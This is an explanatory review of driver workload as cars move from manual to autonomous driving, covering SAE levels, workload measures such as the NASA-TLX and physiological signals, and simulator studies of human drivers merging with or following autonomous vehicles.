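# Driver workload in the transition from human-driven to autonomous vehicles: does automation reduce the demand or shift it?

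## What is driver workload, and which parts of driving does automation take over?

Driver workload is the mental effort that driving requires. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long used it to explain why drivers cope well in some situations and badly in others. As cars take over steering, braking and lane changes, people's roles change. Some people now supervise a car that steers itself, while others are allowed to look away from the road until the car signals that they must drive again. Many still drive ordinary cars but encounter driverless ones in traffic, and a small number work remotely, helping driverless cars that run into difficulties.

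People usually expect automation to leave drivers with less to do. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the reasoning that the driver goes from operating the vehicle to supervising a system, and that supervising should demand less. The rival view is that the demand shifts from physically controlling the car to watching, to dealing with the system itself, or to someone outside the car.

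### Demand, workload and spare capacity

Testing either view requires two terms that everyday speech runs together. *Task demand* is what a situation requires of a driver, whoever the driver is. A wet junction at dusk, with a cyclist on the inside, requires the same looking and judging of everyone who arrives at it at the same speed. *Mental workload* is the share of one person's mental capacity that meeting the demand uses up. Vasta and Biondi speak of the mental resources a person needs to process information, make decisions and act during a task. Dividing those by the resources the person has gives the share:

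workload = capacity the task uses ÷ capacity the driver has

Workload is the share of a driver's available attention that driving demands, and both the demand and the available attention vary. A learner has to think about changing gear, which an experienced driver does without thinking, so the same junction takes a larger share of the learner's attention. Fatigue reduces the attention available, which raises workload even at the same junction. The attention left over is called *spare capacity*. Researchers cannot observe workload or spare capacity directly, so they infer workload from questionnaires, bodily signals and reaction tests, which do not always agree.

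Workload is the effort a driver puts into meeting the demand, so under automation it can be low because the driver isn't meeting the demand. For example, two drivers might have cars that steer themselves but need watching. One checks every movement of the wheel and finds the trip tiring, while the other scrolls through messages and finds it restful. The demand on both is the same, but the second driver's workload is low because they aren't watching the car.

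High workload is harmful because it leaves the driver little spare capacity to respond to something unexpected, such as a child stepping off the kerb. Vasta and Biondi give the example of talking on a phone while driving manually, where the conversation takes resources that driving might need. When demand exceeds the driver's capacity, the driver misses a sign, brakes late, or makes the task easier by slowing down.

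*Underload* is workload so low that alertness and performance suffer. A driver freed from steering could, in principle, use the spare attention to spot hazards. Vasta and Biondi consider this possibility, but cite recent research that suggests drivers instead disengage from driving, look away from the road and pick up their phones. They also note that no single measure reliably separates high workload from low, so there is no agreed point at which underload begins. Whether a fall in workload is beneficial therefore depends on how high it was to begin with and what the driver does with the freed attention.

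### Three levels of the driving task

Driving involves several kinds of work, and automation does not take them over evenly. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, use a three-level scheme common in research on manual driving. At the strategic level, the driver makes a general plan for the trip. At the tactical level, the driver negotiates with traffic, for instance by judging whether a gap at an intersection is big enough to use. At the control level, the driver makes immediate inputs to the vehicle, such as speeding up and slowing down.

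The levels operate on different timescales. A long trip may need one or two strategic decisions an hour, while driving in a busy town requires tactical decisions every few seconds. Work at the control level is continuous. Decisions at one level also affect the others. A driver who set off late may accept a tighter gap, which then requires harder braking.

Researchers devised this scheme for manual driving, and it doesn't include watching a machine drive. Manual drivers watch the road as part of steering. Once the car steers, watching becomes a separate job, and someone has to be responsible for it.

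The standard classification of driving automation, from the engineering society SAE, runs from Level 0 (manual driving) to Level 5 (full automation). It matters for workload mainly because it specifies who must watch the road at each level.

| SAE level | Name used here | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Manual driving, without or with cruise control | The driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | The driver, at all times |
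| 3 | Conditional automation | Nobody in the car while the system is on, but the driver must take over when the car signals |
| 4 and 5 | Autonomous vehicle | Nobody in the car |

### One motorway journey, four kinds of automation

Suppose a driver is about to drive 150 kilometres of motorway. She joins from a slip road, catches up with a slow lorry, meets a lane closure at roadworks halfway along, and leaves at a busy exit. In a fully manual car, she does all of this herself, from choosing the route to staying in her lane.

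**Cruise control** takes over one part of the control level by holding the speed she sets. The adaptive kind also slows down behind the lorry. She still steers, decides whether to overtake, and finds a gap when her lane ends at the roadworks. Steering also keeps her eyes on the road, so watching it hardly feels like a task.

With **partial automation** the car steers as well, so the driver no longer performs the control level. How much of the tactical level the car also takes over depends on the product. In simpler systems she decides when to pass the lorry. A system that Mercedes-Benz announced in November 2026 can start that lane change itself, or move into the right lane for the exit, while the driver's hands are off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that the company says drivers must always be ready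 to take over. Another of its systems covers the whole route, including city streets, but is still Level 2 and needs the driver's direct supervision, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

Two Level 2 cars can thus leave the driver very different amounts of physical work but the same duty to watch. On the motorway, she has to notice if the car misjudges a lorry or traffic cones, and then act in time. The more the car does well, the less often she has to act, but she still has to keep watching.

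**Conditional automation** lifts that duty while its conditions hold. With the system running on the motorway, she may read her messages while the car deals with the lorry. If the system cannot handle roadworks, it signals her to take over before the car reaches them. She then has to put the phone away, work out which lane ends and who is beside her, and merge. This means resuming the tactical and control levels together, at the hardest point of the trip. Her average workload over the whole journey might be low, but it would not show the high demand during the takeover.

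In an **autonomous vehicle** she picks a destination and has no further duties. She still meets roadworks, which are a weakness of current vehicles. On November 5, 2026, three driverless cars belonging to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state barred the company from freeways six days later, citing this and an incident in which a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Remote support staff can step in when such a vehicle runs into a problem, so driving may still create work for someone other than the passenger. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes".

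### Four roles, and why findings do not transfer

The same trip can put a person in any of four positions, and each needs its own evidence.

A person driving a manual car near autonomous vehicles still does the whole driving task, at all three levels. The other traffic is different, because autonomous vehicles may brake earlier or wait longer than human drivers would. The relevant comparison is between the person's workload when driving among autonomous vehicles and when driving among human drivers.

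When *supervising*, the person watches and corrects while the car handles the control level and perhaps much of the tactical level. Researchers usually compare supervising with driving by hand on the same kind of road.

A person standing by for a takeover may do other things but has to be fit to drive at short notice. Demand is low for a long stretch and then jumps, so workload measurements depend largely on when they are taken.

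A person who assists from a distance is not in the vehicle and did not see how the situation arose. A study that measures only the people inside the car will miss this work.

Workload findings for one driver role are a poor guide to another because the driver's task and the condition researchers compare it with both differ. If an experiment shows that people feel less loaded at Level 3 than in manual driving, the reason may be that they were allowed to stop watching the road. Level 2 drivers must keep watching, so the result can't be applied to them. For this reason, Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that dealt only with Level 3 from their meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments). They also excluded studies that dealt only with takeovers. They point out that a 2014 meta-analysis had drawn largely on Level 1 assistance and on highly automated driving at Levels 4 and 5. Its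 pooled result could describe those levels well and still be a poor guide to partial automation.

They also dropped experiments that gave drivers a non-driving task, such as reading messages, only while the automation was on. Any difference in workload in those experiments could have come from the task rather than the automation.

Even for drivers in the same role, findings from an easy situation may not hold in a harder one. Ma and Zhang give an example for manual drivers. Behavioural studies had found that people drive more smoothly behind an autonomous vehicle than behind a human-driven one and keep a longer time to collision (the seconds until the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed), which suggests an easier drive. However, an analysis of Californian crashes found that rear-end collisions made up 64.2% of crashes between human-driven and autonomous vehicles, against 28.3%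 of crashes between human-driven ones.

Ma and Zhang suggest that the two kinds of evidence concern different levels of the driving task. Following a car along a plain stretch of road needs little beyond the control level, whereas many of the crashes happened at intersections, where drivers have to guess what the vehicle in front will do. This reading is plausible, but the percentages alone are not enough to establish it. They are shares of crashes, not rates per kilometre, so they do not show that following an autonomous vehicle is more dangerous overall. They are still a reason not to infer from calm car-following that mixed traffic, in which autonomous and human-driven vehicles share the road, is easy in general.

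A person's role in the car does not depend on the vehicle alone. After the freeway ban, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways without a driver but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. The passengers had nothing to do, while the specialists had to supervise the car, even though the roads were the same and the technology was much the same.

### How far the transition has come by late 2026

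Driverless taxis are now a routine part of traffic in some American cities. Waymo reported more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, all on surface streets after the company paused driverless freeway trips in every market, according to Sataua. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives firmer figures for California from the state's utilities regulator. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month in the state, or about 357,000 a week.

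Ride counts understate how often other drivers encounter robotaxis. Hubbard notes that nearly half the miles in the Californian data were driven without a passenger. An empty robotaxi takes up as much road as an occupied one, and human drivers nearby still have to predict when it will brake or pull out.

Far more drivers are likely to encounter automation as supervisors, in cars they own, but good counts of them are harder to find. Vasta and Biondi cite a 2023 market forecast that Level 2 systems would reach a 60% share in the United States by 2025, which doesn't measure how often owners switch the systems on. The systems carmakers are bringing out make the trend toward supervised driving clear enough. Ashby reports that Mercedes-Benz plans to offer its hands-free motorway system in Germany at the end of 2026 and across the United States during 2027, and its whole-route system in both countries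 in the first half of 2027. The whole-route system is already available in China.

Conditional automation (Level 3) remains rare. The first cars with it reached customers in Japan in 2021 and in Germany in 2022, and it worked only in slow motorway traffic. Little research has therefore been done on real roads. Vasta and Biondi searched the literature in May 2024 and found only one on-road study that compared Level 3 with manual driving. Most of what researchers know about standing by to take over comes from simulators, where drivers are not at risk of injury if they react too late.

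## How is workload measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers estimate workload by asking drivers how hard they worked, giving them a small extra task to see how much attention they have left, or recording heart, skin, eye and brain activity. In manual driving, they can also measure the driving itself. Green's *Determining the Workload of Driving Scenarios using Ratings to Support Safety and Usability Assessments* (2022) lists drifting within the lane and steering wheel movements among the usual measures. Once the car steers itself, these measures describe the car rather than the driver, so studies of automation have to rely on the other methods.

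### Asking drivers: the NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most common workload questionnaire. It began in aviation. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the questionnaire, which she had helped to create, and about 8% of them concerned car drivers. People fill it in during a task or straight afterwards, rating six things from 0 to 100 in steps of 5:

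- **Mental demand:** how much thinking and looking the task required.
- **Physical demand:** how much bodily activity it required.
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure they felt.
- **Performance:** how well they think they did. This scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means a bad result.
- **Effort:** how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well.
- **Frustration:** how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt.

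There are two ways to turn the ratings into one score. The raw score is the plain average of the six. For the weighted score, each person also compares the scales two at a time, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that has more to do with workload. The number of times a person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Here is an invented example. One driver covers the same stretch of motorway twice, once driving and once supervising a car that steers itself.

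| Scale | Driving | Supervising | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 50 | 55 | +5 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 30 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 25 | −15 | 1 |
| Performance | 30 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Effort | 45 | 40 | −5 | 3 |
| Frustration | 25 | 30 | +5 | 4 |
| **Raw score** | **36.7** | **31.7** | **−5.0** | |
| **Weighted score** | **39.0** | **40.0** | **+1.0** | |

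The raw score falls by 5 points, mostly because the driver's hands and feet are resting and she is under less time pressure. Her ratings for mental demand and frustration both rise. Her weighting excludes physical demand, so her weighted score rises slightly on the same answers. The six ratings are therefore more useful than either total for judging whether automation reduces demand or shifts it. Hart also valued the separate scales because they help designers find the source of a problem.

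The evidence does not settle whether the raw or the weighted total is better. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two, and the raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review of workload measurement in human–computer interaction, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) describe the raw score as the approach now recommended. They object to the weights because anyone who chooses consistently between pairs of scales must give the top scale a third of the total weight and the bottom scale none, however close the two are in importance.

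A single score is hard to interpret even without weights. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average was 42, and another in which two groups of people who only had to wait still scored 12.0 and 14.8. They also report evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a 5-point change may represent a different change in workload near the middle of the scale than near the end. There is also no "redline", a score above which workload is too high, and Hart thought researchers were still a long way from finding one that would hold across different tasks.

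Ratings given at the end of a trip are also hard to interpret. Workload has a peak, an average and a running total, and Babaei and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much each contributes to the rating. A driver who has an easy hour and then ten frantic seconds of taking over could honestly give a low or a high rating. Hart adds that what people did just before a task can affect how they rate it, so supervising may seem easy after a stressful manual drive. She also notes that monitoring tasks that look undemanding can get extremely high workload ratings because people are bored, which may explain a high rating from a supervising driver.

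Still, drivers' ratings do follow changes on the road. Green had 24 drivers watch video clips of traffic and rate the workload of driving in each scene against two reference clips. Ratings of the same clip made about an hour apart correlated at 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement). On expressways, a simple formula using the distance to the vehicle ahead and the number of vehicles nearby accounted for more than 82% of the variation in average ratings. These drivers were judging scenes they watched, so the result shows that people can rate the demands of traffic consistently, but it is weaker evidence that they can report their own workload while driving.

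### Testing for spare attention: the detection response task

The detection response task measures workload through drivers' responses to a repeated signal, not their own ratings. It follows *Road vehicles* (2016), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A researcher typically straps a small vibrating motor to the driver's arm and a button to one finger, though some versions signal with a light or sound instead. According to TU Darmstadt, a German technical university, the signal lasts one second or until the driver responds, and the next one follows after a random gap of three to five seconds. A press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts. Earlier presses are too fast to be real reactions, and later ones count as misses.

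Researchers then calculate the average response time and the hit rate, which is the share of signals that drew a valid press. They assume that a driver with little attention to spare will notice the vibration late or miss it.

ISO warns that when a task already needs one or more hand movements a second, slow responses may reflect a busy hand rather than high workload. The standard is meant for secondary tasks, such as using a navigation system, and does not cover the demands of controlling the car. However, it allows researchers to adapt the test to measure those demands, as they do when they compare manual driving with supervising automation.

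The detection response task also adds work. Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare (2021), in *On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load*, found that doing it raised people's ratings of their own workload and widened their pupils about as much as going from an easy condition to the 2-back, a memory test in which people keep track of what came two items earlier. This could matter more for supervising automation than for driving, because pressing a button every few seconds gives a bored driver something to do. The task might partly relieve the underload that researchers are trying to detect.

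A more basic difficulty is that a driver can respond slowly either because heavy traffic is taking all her attention or because nothing has happened for half an hour and she is half asleep. Many researchers assume that performance follows an upside-down U, best at moderate workload and worse at either extreme. A slow response time alone doesn't show whether a driver's workload is too high or too low.

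Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about workload from similar data. Vasta and Biondi describe a 2018 on-road study that interpreted poorer detection during partial automation as a sign of lower workload. In 2019, Jork Stapel and colleagues recorded slower responses from drivers supervising automated Teslas and concluded that monitoring imposed a higher load than manual driving. Vasta and Biondi therefore advise researchers to combine the detection test with ratings or bodily signals. If a driver who responds slowly also has a racing heart and reports high effort, overload is the likelier explanation, whereas a slowing heart and reported drowsiness would suggest underload.

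### Recording the heart, skin, eyes and brain

Bodily signals have the advantage that they can run throughout a drive without interrupting it. None of them responds only to workload.

| Signal | Usual sign of higher workload | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Faster | Physical effort, nerves, caffeine |
| Heart rate variability | Less variation between beats | Physical effort, stress, fast breathing |
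| Skin conductance | Higher level, more frequent peaks | Heat, a sudden noise, strong emotion |
| Pupil size | Wider | Dim light, excitement |
| Gaze | Less scanning, longer looks at one place | Something interesting to look at, sleepy staring |
| Theta power in the brain | Higher | Fatigue |
| Alpha power in the brain | Disputed | Relaxation and fatigue raise it |
| Brain response to an odd sound | Smaller | Drowsiness, ignoring the sounds |

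**Heart rate** is measured in beats per minute with electrodes on the skin. Some researchers treat it as a sign of arousal, meaning how activated the body is, which they distinguish from mental demand. In an earlier on-road study, *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving* (2021), Lohani and colleagues used heart rate to measure arousal, and heart rate variability and the detection response task to measure demand.

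**Heart rate variability** is how much the time between heartbeats varies. The usual measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For example, if four successive gaps between beats last 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 20, −30 and 20. Their squares, 400, 900 and 400, average 567, and the square root of that is about 24 milliseconds. Under mental load the heartbeat tends to become more regular, so RMSSD falls.

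**Skin conductance** rises with sweat. Two electrodes, often on the fingers, pass a tiny current through the skin, and researchers record both the slowly changing level and the short peaks that follow events. Researchers measure **pupil size** with a camera pointed at the eyes. Pupils widen slightly under mental load and much more in the dark, so a tunnel or oncoming headlights can hide the effect of load on a real road.

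**Gaze** recordings show where drivers look and for how long. In studies of merging, researchers have used how long drivers look at other vehicles to estimate workload. But gaze doesn't always reflect mental effort. ISO gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which takes little mental effort but could greatly increase the risk of a crash. Vasta and Biondi analysed gaze separately from workload, as a sign of where drivers direct their attention.

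**Brain activity** is harder to interpret. Electrodes on the scalp pick up small changes in voltage, which software separates into slow and fast rhythms. Alpha is the rhythm at 8 to 12 cycles a second, and theta is slower. Vasta and Biondi write that both usually get stronger with workload and with fatigue. But Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024) state in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* that alpha gets weaker as demand increases and stronger when people relax. They cite driving research in support and link alpha to the brain's damping of sensory input, which would explain why alpha is strong in someone who has stopped paying attention.

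This disagreement can reverse a conclusion. In a 2021 simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, which Vasta and Biondi included in their pooled analysis, 48 people drove for an hour, either by hand or with partial automation. After 40 minutes, the drivers supervising the automation pressed the button more slowly and had more alpha power. The extra alpha power means they were getting overloaded if alpha rises with load, but drifting off if it falls with load. Alpha power can therefore show why their responses were slower only if researchers agree on how it changes with load.

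Another brain measure uses **odd sounds**. The driver hears a long series of identical tones with a rare different one mixed in, and electrodes record the brain's response to the odd tone. A large response suggests spare capacity. In 2017 Solís-Marcos and colleagues tried this with 20 people in a five-minute simulator drive, in a study that Vasta and Biondi summarise. The drivers rated manual driving as more mentally demanding than supervising the automation, but their brains also responded more strongly to the odd tone while they drove manually, which suggests that supervising left them less spare capacity. Perhaps the response was weaker during supervision because they had become less alert.

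### Reliable measures that barely agree

The simplest explanation for such conflicts would be random error, which Lohani and colleagues tested for on real highways. They had 71 drivers, all new to partial automation, try four cars on separate visits: a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90. Each person drove one way with the automation on and the other way by hand, with 18 minutes of data recorded in each direction. The researchers measured heart rate, heart rate variability, alpha power, and response time and hit rate on the detection response task.

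Each measure was fairly consistent from one visit to the next. On a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency), the scores under partial automation were 0.96 for alpha power, 0.80 for heart rate, 0.72 for heart rate variability, 0.69 for response time and 0.62 for hit rate. The measures showed little agreement with one another. Drivers' heart rate had a correlation of −0.04 with response time and 0.03 with alpha power. Lohani and colleagues conclude that the measures reflect different aspects of demand, and that researchers should not treat them as measures of a single underlying quantity.

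That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Consistency across visits partly reflects stable differences between people. Someone with a naturally fast heartbeat will have one on every visit, however demanding the drive is. Comparing each driver only with herself removes that problem, and the correlations were still low. However, all the trips were ordinary highway drives, and demand did not differ reliably between the cars. If workload hardly changed, measures that all respond to it could still look unrelated. A staged failure of the automation would have been a tougher test, but the researchers could not ethically do that on a public road.

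One of the stronger links was between alpha power and drivers' responses to the signals. Drivers with more alpha power tended to press later (a correlation of 0.26) and to miss more signals (−0.30 with hit rate). If Lohani and colleagues are right that alpha falls with demand, at least some of the slow drivers were relaxed or inattentive rather than overworked.

Disagreement between measures can also be useful, because measures that always moved together would be redundant. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014) argue in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* that researchers should record performance, ratings and, where possible, bodily signals, and should not expect them to match. For example, a tired driver may stay in lane as well as ever by trying harder, and the extra effort may show in her ratings or heart rate but not in her performance.

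Studies of automation can reach different answers partly because they measure workload differently. When Vasta and Biondi pooled experiments on partial automation, they found that the result depended on the type of measure.

### Does the NASA-TLX measure workload at all?

Some critics go further and question whether the NASA-TLX, the most popular measure, captures workload. In 2014 the human factors researcher de Winter described its use as growing explosively and suggested that this owed more to the scale's early fame than to its quality. He saw workload as an operational concept, which researchers define by how they measure it and should judge by how well it predicts other things.

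De Waard and Lewis-Evans, replying to him, accepted much of this. They compared workload to IQ, where the test measures "IQ" and not intelligence itself. But they rejected letting a questionnaire stand for the whole concept. People answer from memory, they may not notice that they are trying harder, and in some cultures it is awkward to admit that a task was difficult. Ratings also have no fixed reference point, so de Waard and Lewis-Evans would use them alone only to compare conditions that the same person has experienced. Ratings are therefore weaker evidence in a study where one group drives and a different group supervises.

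Babaei and colleagues explain that the question has been hard to settle because workload can be understood in two ways. If it is a real state that nobody can observe directly, good measures of it should rise and fall together, and often they don't. If it is only a convenient name for what a particular scale produces, a NASA-TLX score means nothing beyond itself, and comparing it with heart rate makes little sense. One review found 68 definitions of the term, so researchers can't easily choose between these views. In their own experiment, which used a computer task rather than driving, Babaei and colleagues found little evidence that the NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire agreed or that either responded well to changes in the task. Green's results for driving are more encouraging.

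*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) responds to a 2024 critique by de Winter and Eisma and accuses them of cherry-picking. It defends the field's concepts, starting from the point that every measure of human experience has limitations. That is fair, but it doesn't tell a researcher which result to believe when two measures conflict. The NASA-TLX is most safely used as a record of how demanding a drive felt, since low ratings don't prove that the driver had attention to spare.

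### A questionnaire for automated vehicles

A different complaint about the NASA-TLX is that it predates automated cars and has no questions about handovers or displays. Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues proposed a replacement designed for conditional automation in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025). They listed influences on workload from earlier research, discussed the list with seven experts and had nine experts check the wording. The result has 19 questions in eight groups. Seven of the questions deal with taking over, and new ones cover trust in the sensors, how the car explains its decisions and how well the driver can do other things.

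Twenty-five students at the University of Salerno completed the questionnaire after 15 minutes in a driving simulator. They had alternated between automated and manual driving three times, solving a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet while the car drove itself. Warnings came five seconds to a minute before each takeover. The answers were consistent with one another (0.86 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), and the total score correlated with the NASA-TLX at 0.6.

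A correlation of 0.6 means the two totals share about 36% of their variation. The physical demand and frustration scales correlated moderately, while the correlations for temporal demand and performance were close to zero. Mosaferchi and colleagues attribute the mismatches to differences between the questions. For example, their temporal demand question covers only the time available for taking over, whereas the NASA-TLX question covers time pressure in the whole task.

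The trial left the more important questions open. All participants went through the same mixture of driving and being driven and answered once at the end, so the trial could not show whether the score rises with workload or distinguishes supervising from driving. Of the eight groups of questions, the three that make the questionnaire new, including those on displays and on the car's explanations, had no NASA-TLX scale to be compared with.

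Some of the wording is also a problem. The item "Having enough time to do take-over reduced my mental load" combines the time available with its effect, so a driver who had plenty of time but would have found the takeover easy anyway has no clear way to answer. Mosaferchi and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and call for larger trials, including on real roads.

### Simulators, real roads and the experimenter in the car

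A study's setting can influence its results as much as what it measures. In a simulator, researchers can show every driver the same lorry at the same moment, keep the lighting constant for pupil recordings, and make the automation fail without hurting anyone. But drivers know they can't be hurt, so they may watch less carefully than they would on a motorway.

Vasta and Biondi pooled 13 groups of drivers from simulators and 13 from real roads, and found no reliable difference between the settings in how partial automation affected workload. In simulators, however, automation led to a large increase in non-driving tasks such as texting (0.76 standard deviations), while on real roads the increase was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Only three of the ten groups in this second comparison came from simulators, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It still suggests that simulator studies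 may exaggerate how readily drivers turn to other tasks.

Road studies can err in the opposite direction, because the driver is rarely alone. Lohani and colleagues had a research assistant in the car on every trip to keep the driving safe and check the recordings, and they acknowledge that this could have changed how people drove. Vasta and Biondi report that an experimenter was present in all but one of the studies they considered. Drivers who know that someone is watching are likely to leave their phones alone and keep their eyes on the road. Because they do more of the work of supervising, their workload may be higher than when they drive alone, and the underload that worries safety researchers may be less likely to appear.

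## Is it more demanding to drive among autonomous vehicles than among human drivers?

Many people will drive near autonomous vehicles long before they ride in one. They still do all the driving, so any change in their workload would come from the other vehicle. An autonomous vehicle might be easier to drive near than a human-driven one, because it can hold a steady speed and doesn't lose patience. It might also be harder, because drivers settle many small conflicts by interpreting each other's behaviour. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that eye contact, turn signals and gestures reduce uncertainty between drivers.

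Experimental results are mixed. Drivers in a Dutch simulator looked at an autonomous vehicle for longer than at a human-driven one, and less often felt safe near it. Drivers in an American simulator showed less stress when an autonomous vehicle braked hard in front of them than when a human-driven car did. Both results can be right, because the two autonomous vehicles behaved quite differently. Many drivers in the Dutch simulator found the autonomous vehicle erratic, while the one in the American simulator held a constant speed until it braked.

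The Dutch experiment comes closest to an ideal test, in which the same person makes the same manoeuvre with both kinds of vehicle.

### Merging with a car that has no driver

In a virtual-reality driving experiment at Delft University of Technology, 20 people took part in pairs. Each had a headset, a steering wheel and pedals, and wore noise-cancelling headphones so that they couldn't talk to each other. In each pair, one person drove along a single-lane highway while the other joined from a ramp, and they had to work out who would go first. Cruise control held both cars' speeds until the start of the merging lane, where a sound and a road sign signalled the drivers to take over the pedals.

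After ten practice runs, each participant drove 40 trials in random order, half on the highway and half on the ramp. In each position, they met the other participant ten times and a computer-controlled car ten times. Scarì and colleagues told them that they would only meet each other. The participants' cars were yellow and blue and the computer-controlled cars were green and grey, but nobody explained the colours to them.

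The software was a modified version of an influential research controller that Sadigh and colleagues designed. Controllers of this type use a model of human driving to predict how the other driver will respond to each action the car could take, then choose the action that scores best on goals such as safety and comfort. The Delft team had to reset the weights on those goals to suit their simulator, so how the car drove was partly their choice.

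To estimate workload, the researchers measured how long each driver looked at the other car, from the moment the driver had control until the merging car crossed the lane marking. They assumed that people look more often and for longer when an encounter is harder to handle. In one typical trial between two people, the driver on the highway looked four times, for 2.2 seconds in total. Drivers looked at the autonomous vehicle for significantly longer than at a human-driven car, whether they were on the highway or on the ramp.

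The drivers also pressed buttons on the steering wheel throughout to show how safe they felt. By the time the merging car crossed the line, they felt safe less often and unsafe more often if the other car was autonomous. Scarì and colleagues report that it was the drivers joining from the ramp who felt less safe.

Collisions were rare. Drivers on the highway collided with the autonomous vehicle in 5 of 200 trials and drivers on the ramp in 6 of 200, or about 3%. When the other driver was human, the counts were 2 and 1, or about 1%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 collisions the experiment had little chance of detecting a real one. The researchers excluded these trials from the rest of the analysis. Because 11 of the 14 involved the autonomous vehicle, this probably removed some of the most demanding encounters with it and may have made the gap in workload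 look smaller.

Afterwards, 13 of the 20 said they had noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", whether to accelerate or stop. Others described abrupt speed changes, aggressive driving, or cars that would "slow down, skid and crash". Seven of the 13 said they had become more cautious in response, and five said they had taken the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead.

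These comments support the view that people looked longer because they couldn't tell what the car would do. But looking time alone is weak evidence of workload. Scarì and colleagues also report total looking time, not the share of each encounter spent looking. If the autonomous vehicle hesitated and the merge took longer, the total would rise even if drivers divided their attention as before. A longer encounter means more work overall, but not necessarily harder work at any given moment. Workload ratings or pupil-size recordings would have helped separate the two.

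The simulated cars had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to check on the other car. The researchers counted any look beyond 50 degrees to the side as a check, even if the driver's eyes never landed on the car. Some participants found the headset tiring, which may have made them turn less in later trials. These limitations don't easily explain the result, because they applied to both kinds of partner and drivers met the partners in random order. But they do make the size of the difference a poor guide to real roads, where a glance at a mirror is often enough.

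The more serious limit is that the experiment tested only one controller, with one set of weights. Most participants were students and researchers at the university, and their average age was 26. The result shows that an autonomous vehicle can make merging more demanding for the people around it, even when they believe a person is driving it, but not that autonomous vehicles generally do.

It also bears on whether automation reduces demand or shifts it. On the measures that engineers usually report, such as collisions and successful merges, this controller did about as well as a person, perhaps partly because the human drivers watched it more closely and many gave it more room. A passenger in such a car could have relaxed while the driver in the next lane did extra work.

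### Hard braking by the car in front

The American experiment studied how people follow a car rather than how they negotiate with one. In *Integrating Driving Simulator Experiment Data with a Multi-Agent Connected Automated Vehicles Simulation*, Wang, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020) put people in a full-size Ford at Oregon State University, mounted on a platform that tilts to imitate braking and acceleration. Of the 39 participants, 36 finished and three stopped because they felt sick. Their ages ranged from 18 to 69 and averaged 27.

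Each person followed a human-driven car and an autonomous vehicle at speed limits of 45 and 65 miles per hour (72 and 105 km/h). They also followed one of each at 55 miles per hour (89 km/h) until it braked hard to a stop. The autonomous vehicles had "Self-Driving" written across the back and never varied their speed or position in the lane. The speed of the human-driven cars varied randomly by up to 5 miles per hour in either direction.

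The researchers recorded each driver's skin conductance and counted the peaks per minute while the car in front was braking. The rate was 70% higher behind the human-driven car than behind the autonomous one, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Chand, Jashami and colleagues (2025) later published the same experiment in a journal as *Evaluation of the human interaction with automated vehicles on highways*, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

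The figure comes from only 21 drivers, because a weak wireless signal spoiled the recordings of the other 15. It is also coarse, because a car braking hard from 55 miles per hour can stop in about five seconds, and in that time one extra skin conductance peak adds 12 to the rate per minute. Skin conductance also rises with fright, so "stress", the term Wang and colleagues use, describes what they measured better than "workload" does.

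The cause of the difference is also uncertain, because the car marked "Self-Driving" was always the one that drove steadily. People may have stayed calmer because they trusted it, or equally because it had been easy to follow until then, whereas the human-driven car had kept them adjusting their speed. The comparison is therefore partly between a steady car and an unsteady one, although in real traffic a person can drive smoothly and an autonomous vehicle can brake for no obvious reason.

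Drivers were less stressed behind the autonomous vehicle, but they did not crash less often. Six ran into the back of the autonomous vehicle and four into the human-driven car, which is too few to show a difference. All six who hit the autonomous vehicle blamed themselves, while two of the four who hit the human-driven car blamed the car in front. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers may have had more confidence in the autonomous vehicle. They also warn that a weaker bodily response to its braking could make rear-end crashes more likely. If so, the lower stress would indicate that drivers were less ready to respond, although they needed to react just as quickly.

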